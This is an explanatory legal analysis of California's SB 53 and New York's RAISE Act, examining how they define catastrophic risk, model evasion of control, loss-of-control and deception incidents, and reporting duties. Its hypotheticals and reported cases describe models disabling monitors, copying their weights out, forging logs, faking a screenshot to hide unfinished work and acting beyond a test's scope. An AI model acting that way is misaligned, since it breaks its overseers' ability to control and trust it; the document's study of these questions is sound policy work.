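# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define AI models acting autonomously or evading control

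## What the two laws require and where the control clauses sit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. They require those companies to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report certain serious incidents to the state. In both laws, the possible catastrophes include some in which a model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. They also include some in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

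Researchers speak of "loss of control" when an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it and those people cannot reliably correct it or shut it down. The system may be pursuing a goal its developers never intended, or it may have disabled the monitoring that would have caught it. Unlike misuse, in which a person uses a working system to cause harm, loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm.

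AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text of SB 53. In the act's opening findings, California's legislature listed "loss of control" alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as a reason for concern about advanced systems. New York's legislature reused most of that sentence in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), but ended it at "catastrophic risks" and left out the examples. Both legislatures also used "loss of control" to name one kind of incident that a developer must report, but neither defined it.

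### Which companies and models the laws cover

Coverage depends on computing power and revenue, and both states use the same thresholds. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can pass the threshold after its first version. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model, and the law applies even if they have not sold it.

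A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties related to control apply only to large developers.

Neither threshold measures what a model can do. A highly capable model trained with less computing power is not a frontier model, however it behaves. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their other models. California's legislators wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may call for more legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department's review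 does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the control clauses.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. California's law has no such territorial limit and may therefore apply to developers outside the state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

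### What developers must do

Some duties apply to every frontier developer. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report giving the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns risk. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

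A large frontier developer must also write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations the developer applies, its use of outside assessors, and its security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output). The tenth topic, which comes closest to loss of control, is the catastrophic risk from the developer's own internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

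Large developers must also include in each transparency report a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Hiring them is optional in California and New York. Illinois made it compulsory, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Both laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. A model that a company keeps for its own staff needs no such report, though it could still escape the company's control. For internal use, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose the alternative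 schedule and notify the state, while in New York the state must agree to it. These summaries stay confidential. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-related material from the documents they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions.

Each state imposes duties that the other does not. California forbids frontier developers to stop employees who work on critical safety risks from disclosing a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or to punish them for doing so. In these protections, the definition of catastrophic risk covers every foundation model, so these employees can also report dangers from models below the 10^26-operation threshold. New York's law has no whistleblower chapter, but it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact people, renew it every two years, and pay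 a share of the cost of administering the law.

### How the control clauses switch the duties on

In both laws, the clauses on autonomous crime and evasion are part of the definition of "catastrophic risk". In outline, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of a listed kind. One kind is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The autonomous-crime clause adds cyberattacks and four crimes, when a model commits them with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The evasion clause adds a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

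The definition of catastrophic risk takes effect through the provisions that use the term, which include nearly every important duty in these laws. The framework is a set of protocols for catastrophic risk. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk for the public and the state, and the ban on false statements also concerns such risk. Two of the four kinds of reportable incident depend on the definition too.

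Suppose a large developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can switch off the software that monitors it and copy itself to a rented server. The discovery breaks neither law, but the developer must work out whether a model with that ability could foreseeably contribute to harm on the scale set by the definition. If it could, the developer has to apply the mitigations its framework prescribes. It has to cover its assessment of the model's internal use in its next summary to the state, and if it releases the model, it has to summarise its assessment and the result in the transparency report. It may release the model unless its own framework rules that out, but it must not announce that testing found no such risk.

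A developer's obligations therefore depend mostly on its own framework. Neither law sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop. The developer chooses and publishes its own thresholds and responses, and breaks the law if it then fails to comply with them. If it promises to withhold any model able to defeat its monitoring, it must do so, but if it promises only a further internal review, it has to conduct only the review. California's legislators wrote in their findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they did not create a general duty of care.

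Neither law makes a model's conduct a crime. The list of crimes determines which incidents count, and nobody faces prosecution under SB 53 or the RAISE Act because a model did something on it. Both acts leave other laws in place, so prosecutors and victims keep any case they would otherwise have against a person or a company. Neither act requires developers to be able to shut a model down. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required this, but CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

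### Deadlines, enforcers and penalties

The two laws diverge most in how fast a developer must report an incident and in what happens if it does not.

| | SB 53 (California) | Amended RAISE (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination, or of facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred |
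| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Enforcer | Attorney General only | Attorney General; the new office for disclosure filings |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
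| Penalty for a missing disclosure statement | None (no such filing) | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessments |

If a developer discovered an incident on the morning of 1 March, it would have until 4 March to report it in New York and until 16 March in California. New York's reporting period can also start earlier, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough. Under the 24-hour rule, the developer reports to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as a police force or a public safety agency, which need not be the office that collects ordinary reports.

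A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company over the $500 million threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's maximum penalties were ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million, before the amendment. In both states, the main penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident has broken the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty from it under that section.

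New York's office may write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. SB 53 lets Cal OES make rules only to designate federal reporting rules at least roughly as strict as California's, which developers can then follow instead. New York has the same option but requires copies of the federal reports. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Annual reports will give the public anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

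### Status of the laws in December 2026

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the original article with a new one using California's definitions (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The amendment also moved the effective date from the ninetieth day after enactment to 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, California's duties apply to developers, and New York's begin in a few weeks.

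Neither Congress nor a court appears to have changed the status of either law by early December 2026, although the federal government has been trying to curb state AI regulation for more than a year. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. The Justice Department set up a task force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was supposed to list the "onerous" state laws by 11 March, but had not done so when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed the order's progress in June.

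The litigation so far has concerned other statutes. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's AI law, the only state law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Proskauer thought this was the government's first attempt under the order to have a state AI law struck down (*Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026). xAI has also sued over California's AB 2013, which covers the disclosure of training data. The trial court refused to suspend AB 2013, and xAI's appeal was pending when Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

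Congress is the more likely source of change. On 23 July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national framework for advanced models (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors had narrowed how far the bill would override state law since a draft in June, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. A draft under negotiation in the Senate would go further in both federal oversight and preemption of state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, give the federal government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

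## The definition of catastrophic risk, word by word

California and New York define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive and the amended RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website differ here only in numbering, numerals and punctuation. In both states, a danger is a catastrophic risk if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
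2. It comes from a developer's work with a frontier model, which includes developing, storing, using or deploying it.
3. That work would "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damaged or lost.
5. The harm arises from a single incident.
6. In that incident a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime, or evades control.
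7. No exclusion applies.

A risk must meet every condition in the definition to count as catastrophic, but either kind of harm is enough, and so is any one of the three listed acts.

Both legislatures defined "property" and "frontier model" but not "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "incident", "cyberattack", "oversight", "evading", "control" or "user". A court would start from the ordinary meaning of the undefined words. California's legislators told courts to construe their act liberally to achieve its purposes. New York's did not, but the state's new office can write rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the office defines "control" or "cyberattack", that word could come to mean different things in the two states.

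### Risk and contribution

Because the definition describes a risk, a developer has to apply it before anything has gone wrong. Courts usually judge foreseeability by what a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated. If they do so here, a developer cannot make a danger unforeseeable by declining to test for it. "Material" presumably rules out trivial or far-fetched risks, but neither legislature attached a probability to it. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.05% chance per year that its model will contribute to a disaster with 500 deaths. The text would allow the developer to dismiss that risk as immaterial because the chance is small, or to call it material because of the number of lives at stake.

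The developer's part in the harm can be small. A company can create a catastrophic risk just by storing an unreleased model, or by deploying a model that a customer then misuses, since the deployment made the misuse possible. To "materially contribute" to a disaster also requires less than causing it. If a criminal, a careless electricity company and a model all play a substantial part in a blackout, the model has contributed materially.

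The New York State Assembly's print of the bill includes a sentence, absent from California's law, that preserves a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. That may help a company in a dispute after an accident, but the risk still meets the definition because several parties can contribute materially to the same harm.

Summaries of the definition tend to lose these details. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, described catastrophic risks as those that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". A developer that relied on this description would look for models that cause disasters on their own and leave out serious injuries.

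### How much harm, and in how many incidents

"More than 50 people" means at least 51. Deaths and serious injuries most naturally count together, because a single number follows both, so an accident that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 others passes the threshold with a total of 55. Property damage is counted separately, so an accident that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $990 million of property meets neither threshold.

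It is less clear whether the injury must be physical. The legislatures wrote only "serious injury" in the definition of catastrophic risk, but "bodily injury" in the list of incidents that developers must report and "serious physical injury" in the 24-hour rule. Courts often presume that different words in one statute have different meanings, so a lawyer could argue that severe psychological harm to 51 people would be enough. A developer would answer that "injury", next to "death", ordinarily means physical harm.

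These thresholds are high by international standards. CSIS notes that under the EU's AI Act, the death of one person, or serious harm to one, can count as a serious incident.

Both states define property as tangible or intangible, which should include bank balances, data and patents as well as buildings. The harm must still be damage to property or loss of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, used the broader term "economic damages" in its summary of SB 53. Suppose a cyberattack closes several ports for a week, ruining $200 million of equipment and cargo and causing businesses to lose $3 billion in sales. The economic damage is $3.2 billion, but on the ordinary reading only the $200 million is damage to property, so the attack falls far below the threshold.

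Falls in share prices do not count either, since both acts disregard any "loss of value of equity". A $20 billion fall in the value of the port operators' shares after the attack would not change the result. The exclusion would not apply if a model stole $1.2 billion of shares from their owners, because the model would have taken the property itself.

A developer's model weights are probably intangible property too. If a model copied its own weights to a public website, the developer would keep its copy but lose the secrecy that made the weights valuable. That may or may not be a "loss of property." If it is, a model could pass the $1 billion threshold by harming only its developer.

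The single-incident requirement must apply to deaths and injuries as well as to property damage, even though it comes directly after the property threshold. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, labels the harm to people (a) and the harm to property (b), with the words "arising from a single incident" following directly after (b). Courts sometimes apply a qualifying phrase only to the words immediately before it. If they did so here, the single-incident condition and the whole list of acts would limit only the property threshold, and any foreseeable risk of 51 deaths from a frontier model would count, whatever the model did. The legislatures can hardly have meant that, because they put help with nuclear and biological weapons first on the list, and on this reading that entry would matter only for weapons that destroyed property.

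### The exclusions

Besides the rule on equity, both definitions exclude three kinds of risk. California's legislators added exclusions late in the bill's passage to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

One exclusion covers information that a model outputs if people can already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It matters mainly for weapons, where the danger lies in what a model tells someone. It should rarely help a developer with the other two clauses. If a model runs attack code from a public website against a hospital, for example, the harm comes from running the code.

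Another exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government". A military operation in which a model lawfully selects targets without supervision is outside the definition, even if it kills hundreds of people. The exclusion doesn't cover unlawful federal activity, or anything done by a state police force or a foreign army. It is harder to apply when a model that the military is using lawfully stops obeying orders. The government would have a good argument that its activity was lawful throughout, but an attack that it never ordered and tried to stop is difficult to describe as its activity.

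The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It seems redundant, because an earlier condition already requires a material contribution.

### The autonomous-crime clause

This clause applies only if the model itself engages in the conduct. If the model writes malicious software and a person launches it, the model has helped with a cyberattack but has not carried one out. The legislatures treated expert help as enough only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

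The conduct must be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Those four crimes require a mental element that a machine may lack, so it is unclear how to apply them to a model. The clause covers no other conduct. If a model acting without supervision set a fire that destroyed $2 billion of goods in a warehouse district but hurt nobody, the clause would not apply.

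The definition lists "cyberattack" separately from the four crimes, so a cyberattack counts whether or not a person who did the same thing would be guilty of an offence. Neither act defines the word, but California defines it for schools, which must report cyberattacks to a centre within Cal OES. Cal OES's leaflet for schools, *Reporting Cyberattacks* (2024), defines a cyberattack as either altering, deleting, damaging or destroying systems or data through unauthorised access, or denying access to legitimate users without authorisation. This definition is due to be repealed on 1 January 2027, according to the copy of the statute on a legal research site, Counsel Stack's *California § 35265* (2022).

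An earlier version of the school law's definition, described in a California State Assembly analysis, covered any attempt to damage, disrupt or gain unauthorised access to a computer system. Suppose a model breaks into a drug company's servers and copies the formula for an unreleased medicine, but changes nothing and locks nobody out. This would be a cyberattack under the earlier version but not the final one. If a court gave "cyberattack" in SB 53 the narrower meaning, the break-in would count only if copying the formula was theft.

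The clause also requires that the model act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In ordinary English, "no" before a list like this means that every item is absent. On that reading, the clause doesn't cover conduct that is subject to a meaningful amount of any one of the three.

Suppose an engineer at a shipping company asks a model to test the company's network for weaknesses. The engineer approves the model's plan at 6 p.m. and goes home. Overnight, the model issues 4,000 commands, follows a connection into a supplier's network and encrypts the supplier's data. Nobody looks at the logs until 8 a.m.

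The better view is that the attack had no meaningful oversight, because nobody was watching or in a position to notice that the model had gone beyond its task. The developer could argue that approving the plan was oversight, particularly if the plan set limits, or that it was a human intervention at the most important moment. But the statutory words describe how the model carried out the conduct, and the approval came before any of it. The engineer also approved a test of the company's own network, not an attack on somebody else's. The case for oversight would be stronger if the system had paused and alerted the engineer before it left the company's network.

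The clause appears to apply even if the engineer wanted the attack, because nothing in it depends on whether a person intended the result. For example, a criminal might give a model one instruction and leave it unattended. The criminal chose the crime, but the model carried it out without supervision, as the clause requires. The clause therefore covers some deliberate misuse as well as cases where a model acts on its own initiative.

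The word "meaningful" prevents a developer or user from avoiding the clause by keeping a person nominally in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what control over AI consists of, gives one account of real oversight. For military decisions, it calls for a person with adequate training, support and knowledge of the field, and warns that this safeguard stops being useful when the person treats the AI's suggestion as effectively unchallengeable. Neither legislature adopted this standard, but it fits the word "meaningful". A person who approves 600 commands in an hour has an average of six seconds for each, and by this standard provides little meaningful oversight.

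Other arrangements are harder to classify. An employee might read one command in 20 and have the power to stop the rest. A second AI model might do all the monitoring, which is not human oversight unless that model alerts a person who can respond. Or someone might notice a theft and shut the model down after most of the money is gone. The shutdown is a human intervention, but a court could treat the model's earlier conduct separately because no one had intervened by then.

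### The evasion clause

The evasion clause reads "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It does not require a crime or a lack of supervision, so it would still apply if a model got round a team that was watching it and sending it commands to stop. The clause also does not require the model to deceive anyone or its escape to last.

The clause applies only if the model evades something. If a power failure locks a developer out of its own servers while a model keeps running elsewhere, the developer has lost control without the model evading anything. A harder case is a model that deletes a time limit so that it can finish a task, perhaps with no aim of escaping anyone. In everyday speech "evading" often implies a purpose, as when someone evades the police, but biologists also write of bacteria evading the immune system without suggesting that bacteria have plans. Since the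 clause doesn't mention intent, a court could well apply it to the deleted time limit.

"Control" could mean only the power to direct a model and stop it, or it could include the technical safeguards around the model. The acts use other terms elsewhere. The framework must cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and one kind of reportable incident involves a model that subverts its developer's "controls or monitoring". If these phrases mean something different from "control", a model that hid its activity from a monitoring system but obeyed every instruction would not have evaded control. The counterargument is that a developer needs to see what a model is doing in order to direct it. California's rule of liberal construction supports that argument, and so does common sense when the hidden activity causes the harm.

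*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the act, shortens the evasion clause to "loss of control", a term that researchers and regulators use rather differently. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk that people become unable to reliably direct a model, change it or shut it down. That would include a model that nobody can shut down because of a design fault. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, also applies the term to systems that repeatedly improve themselves, even if they don't resist oversight. Under the two state laws, neither self-improvement alone nor a gradual transfer of decisions to a model that people willingly obeyed would be evasion.

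The state laws are broader in other respects. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, limits loss of control to systems "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A model that ignored its operators for ten minutes and then shut down normally would not meet that definition, but it could meet the evasion clause if more than 50 people might be killed or seriously injured in those ten minutes.

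#### When the developer and the user disagree

Because the legislatures wrote "developer or user", a model only has to evade one of them, even if the other remains fully in control. This makes sense when a company's model ignores its customer without the developer knowing, but it causes trouble when the developer and the user want different things.

Developers routinely train models to refuse some requests. On a literal reading, a model that refuses a request has evaded the user's control, because the user cannot make it comply. This usually has no legal effect, because a refusal seldom endangers more than 50 people. But suppose an electricity company manages its network with a model whose developer has trained it never to disconnect a hospital. An operator tells the model to cut power to a failing substation that supplies a hospital, and the model refuses. The substation explodes and seriously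 injures 60 people. If the developer could have foreseen such an accident, the risk of it counts as catastrophic on the literal reading, even though the model did what its developer intended.

A narrower reading is that a user has only as much control as the developer allows, so a refusal under the developer's rules takes nothing away from the user. Evasion also usually suggests slipping away or getting round something, which an open refusal does not do. This reading avoids the odd conclusion that a developer creates evasion by adding safeguards. But it lets the developer decide how much control a user has, even though the legislatures named the user separately. The operator who could not cut the power would probably say that the model was out of control. A court that wanted to give the word "user" some effect might accept the narrower reading for ordinary refusals but not for a model that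 blocks an emergency command to the user's own equipment.

A model can also obey its user and disregard its developer. This happens when a user "jailbreaks" the model, which means wording requests so that it ignores the developer's restrictions. If that counts as evasion, the clause covers a large part of deliberate misuse, including crimes that a person supervises from start to finish, and the limit that the legislatures put in the autonomous-crime clause matters much less. The better reading is therefore probably that the user, not the model, has evaded the developer's control. That distinction is less clear if the model goes on to hide what it is doing from the developer's monitoring.

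It is also unclear who counts as the user. A hospital may buy an AI service from a software company that built it on a frontier model. The hospital, the software company and the nurse using the service could each claim to be the user, and the model may be unable to obey all three. If a thief steals the weights and runs the model, the thief is presumably a user too. In that case, the developer has lost all control of the model even though the model has not evaded anyone.

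### Four cases with numbers

In each of the following cases, we assume that the developer could foresee the danger, the model contributed materially to the harm, and no exclusion applies.

A model running a chemical plant ignores an operator's command to shut down. The gas leak that follows seriously injures exactly 50 people and causes $300 million in property damage. The model has evaded its user's control in a single incident, but the harm is one person short of the threshold. A developer assessing the plant beforehand would not have predicted exactly 50 injuries. If a leak could plausibly have injured between 10 and 200 people, there was a risk of more than 50 injuries, which may have been a catastrophic risk even though the actual leak fell short.

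In the second case, a model that manages a company's cash moves $1.2 billion overnight into accounts it has opened for itself, and nobody approves or watches the transfers. The risk is catastrophic if a person who did the same thing would have committed theft. The loss exceeds the $1 billion threshold and comes from one incident, so the result depends on the lack of oversight. If the treasurer had understood and approved each transfer, the autonomous-crime clause would not apply. If the bank recovers $300 million the next morning, the company is only $900 million short, and it is unclear from the text whether to measure the loss before or after the recovery.

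Now suppose the model steals the same $1.2 billion in 12,000 thefts of $100,000, each from a different company, over ten months. Each theft is only one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so whether the risk is catastrophic depends on whether the thefts count as a single incident. A prosecutor could point out that one model used one method throughout. Most people would call the thefts one incident if they had all happened within an hour through the same software flaw, but ten months of separate thefts look more like a series. Under the ordinary meaning of the words, the risk is probably not catastrophic, although a prosecutor could use California's rule of liberal construction to argue that it is.

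Finally, a criminal gang jailbreaks a model and uses it to attack a power grid. A gang member with the necessary expertise reads and approves each of the model's 300 commands. The attack kills 80 people and destroys $2 billion of equipment, well over both thresholds. The autonomous-crime clause does not apply to this cyberattack because it had meaningful human supervision. The attack can meet the definition only if obeying the gang counts as the model evading its developer's control. If a court decides that the gang, rather than the model, evaded the developer's control, the risk of such an attack is not a catastrophic risk under either law.

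## Which events must be reported

A developer that finds a catastrophic risk has to handle it under its own framework, but it does not have to report the finding as an incident. The reporting duty depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
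- harm "resulting from the materialization of a ...";
- a loss-of-control incident, in which loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a deception incident, in which a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and only if it did not occur in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

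California and New York use the same words for all four kinds of reportable event. Illinois does too, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

Evading control is not on the list. The evasion clause matters when a developer assesses risk, because it describes one way a catastrophe could come about. If a model actually evades control, the developer has to report it only if the event also fits one of the four kinds, and an escape that hurts nobody usually won't. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom asked officials to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition.

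### Incidents that need an injury

The first kind of incident begins when a developer loses control of a model's weights. The legislatures did not specify who must take them, so the taker could be a foreign intelligence service, a disgruntled employee or the model itself, if it copies its weights elsewhere without permission.

The loss of the weights is not reportable until someone dies or is injured as a result. Suppose thieves steal a company's best model in January, and in October a criminal who bought a copy uses it to shut down a hospital's network, injuring a patient. The developer has nothing to report under this heading for nine months, however dangerous the model is. In October it could still argue that the criminal's choices, rather than the theft, caused the injury. It may also not know that the criminal used its model.

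California's whistleblower chapter has its own version of this item, which adds damage to or loss of property. This version helps determine which employees the chapter protects, since it covers those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not change what the company must report. An employee whose job is to prevent thefts that would cause only financial loss could therefore be protected as a whistleblower, although the company need not report such a theft.

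Loss-of-control incidents have a much lower threshold than catastrophic risk. One injury is enough, even a minor one. If a frontier model driving a hospital's delivery robot ignores a command to stop and breaks a nurse's toe, the developer must report it. Property damage doesn't count, so a model that locks out its operators and destroys $900 million of equipment without hurting anyone has not caused a loss-of-control incident.

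Neither legislature defined "loss of control", so its relation to the evasion clause is uncertain. It seems broader in one way, since a developer can lose control of a model because of a power failure, even if the model has evaded nothing. If that model goes on adjusting patients' medication and one of them receives an overdose, loss of control has arguably caused an injury. But the causal test is stricter, because the loss of control must cause the injury, whereas a catastrophic risk requires only a material contribution from the developer's work with the model. If the robot would have hit the nurse even if it had obeyed the command, the developer could argue that the loss of control didn't cause the injury.

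The legislatures also did not specify whose control matters. They wrote "developer or user" in the evasion clause but named neither here. A developer might argue that it never lost control of the robot because it could have disabled the model remotely at any time. Accepting that argument would exclude many accidents on customers' premises, where an operator is usually the first to lose control. A court applying California's rule of liberal construction would probably reject the argument.

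### How much harm from a catastrophic risk

The meaning of harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is less clear. The harm itself may have to pass the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, or it may be enough that a risk of that size materialized and caused some harm.

Suppose a model that runs a water treatment plant locks out the plant's operators and raises the chlorine dose to a dangerous level. The operators regain control after two hours, before any of the water reaches a household, but another hour would have poisoned thousands of people. Repairs cost $4 million. If the actual harm must pass the threshold, the developer has nothing to report under this heading. If lesser harm is enough, the developer must report the event because of the $4 million in repairs, provided the danger met the rest of the definition of catastrophic risk.

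The stricter reading fits ordinary usage. People say that a risk of flooding has materialised when there is a flood, not when the river rises and then falls again. Likewise, a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths materialises only when those deaths occur. Arnold and Llerena read the provision this way. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) apparently does too, since it describes this kind of incident as "materialized catastrophic harm". The stricter reading also fits the rest of the list. The legislatures limited loss-of-control incidents to death and bodily injury, and that limit would have much less effect if a developer had to report $4 million in repairs anyway.

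The first argument for the broader reading is that the legislatures attached no number to the word "harm". The definition of catastrophic risk also has two parts, an amount of harm and a kind of incident, such as a model evading control. One could say that the risk materialised when the model locked the operators out of the water plant, and that the repairs resulted from that. The California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill said the purpose of reporting was to track "severe or high-risk events", and the lockout was high-risk. Both legislatures wrote in their findings that prompt reports would inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". A report filed after 51 people have died does little for that purpose because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the government and the public would already know about a disaster on that scale.

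The stricter reading is probably right because it gives "materialization" its normal meaning. But a developer could not safely rely on it in California, where courts must interpret the act liberally. New York's new office could settle the question by rule, but Cal OES has no comparable power. Cal OES's public page for its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the text of the act but doesn't explain which events qualify.

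### Deception without harm

A deception incident is the only kind that a developer must report even if it has caused no harm. To count as one, an event must meet all of the other conditions, which are demanding.

The model must use "deceptive techniques", a term neither legislature defined. Forging a log entry or feeding false readings to a monitoring system would surely qualify, but open disobedience would not, however serious. It is less clear whether a model qualifies if it takes an unexpected route to its goal and doesn't mention it. Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is notoriously difficult to define, especially if the definition depends on what an AI agent intended. A court could avoid that problem by asking whether the conduct would mislead a reasonable engineer, but neither act requires this test.

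The deception must also target the developer. A model that lies to a customer, a cloud provider or a regulator falls outside the provision, even though evading a user's control is enough under the definition of catastrophic risk. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case where the target would matter. The AI company Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Even if the applications were deceptive, they deceived the State Department and not Anthropic, which told the government about them anyway.

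For deception to count, the model must also be trying to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena mention a model that was asked to update a web app, a case that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had observed or heard about.

The model took a screenshot of a fake version of the app instead of doing the work. This was deceptive, but it hid unfinished work rather than disabling anyone's safeguards. A model would meet this condition if it faked a screenshot to convince its developer that a monitoring program was still running. The attempt would count even if it failed, because the provision covers the use of deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls.

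Finally, the deception must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The legislatures didn't specify the baseline for this increase. If it is the developer's last assessment, a developer that already expected its model to tamper with logs could argue that discovering the tampering did not increase the risk, and the most pessimistic developers would have the least to report. A more sensible baseline is a model that does not deceive its developer, though the developer would still have to connect the deception to a possible disaster of the required size.

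Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. They also object to the condition in principle, because a developer often cannot tell whether an event shows increased risk, or even deception, until someone has investigated it. Reports are supposed to provide the information for that investigation.

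### The evaluation exclusion

Developers run tests that give a model a chance to deceive them. For example, engineers might leave a monitoring program unprotected, give the model a reason to switch it off, and then ask it what happened. If the model switches the program off and lies about it, the test has worked as intended. Without an exclusion for such tests, the developers that tested most thoroughly might have to file the most reports.

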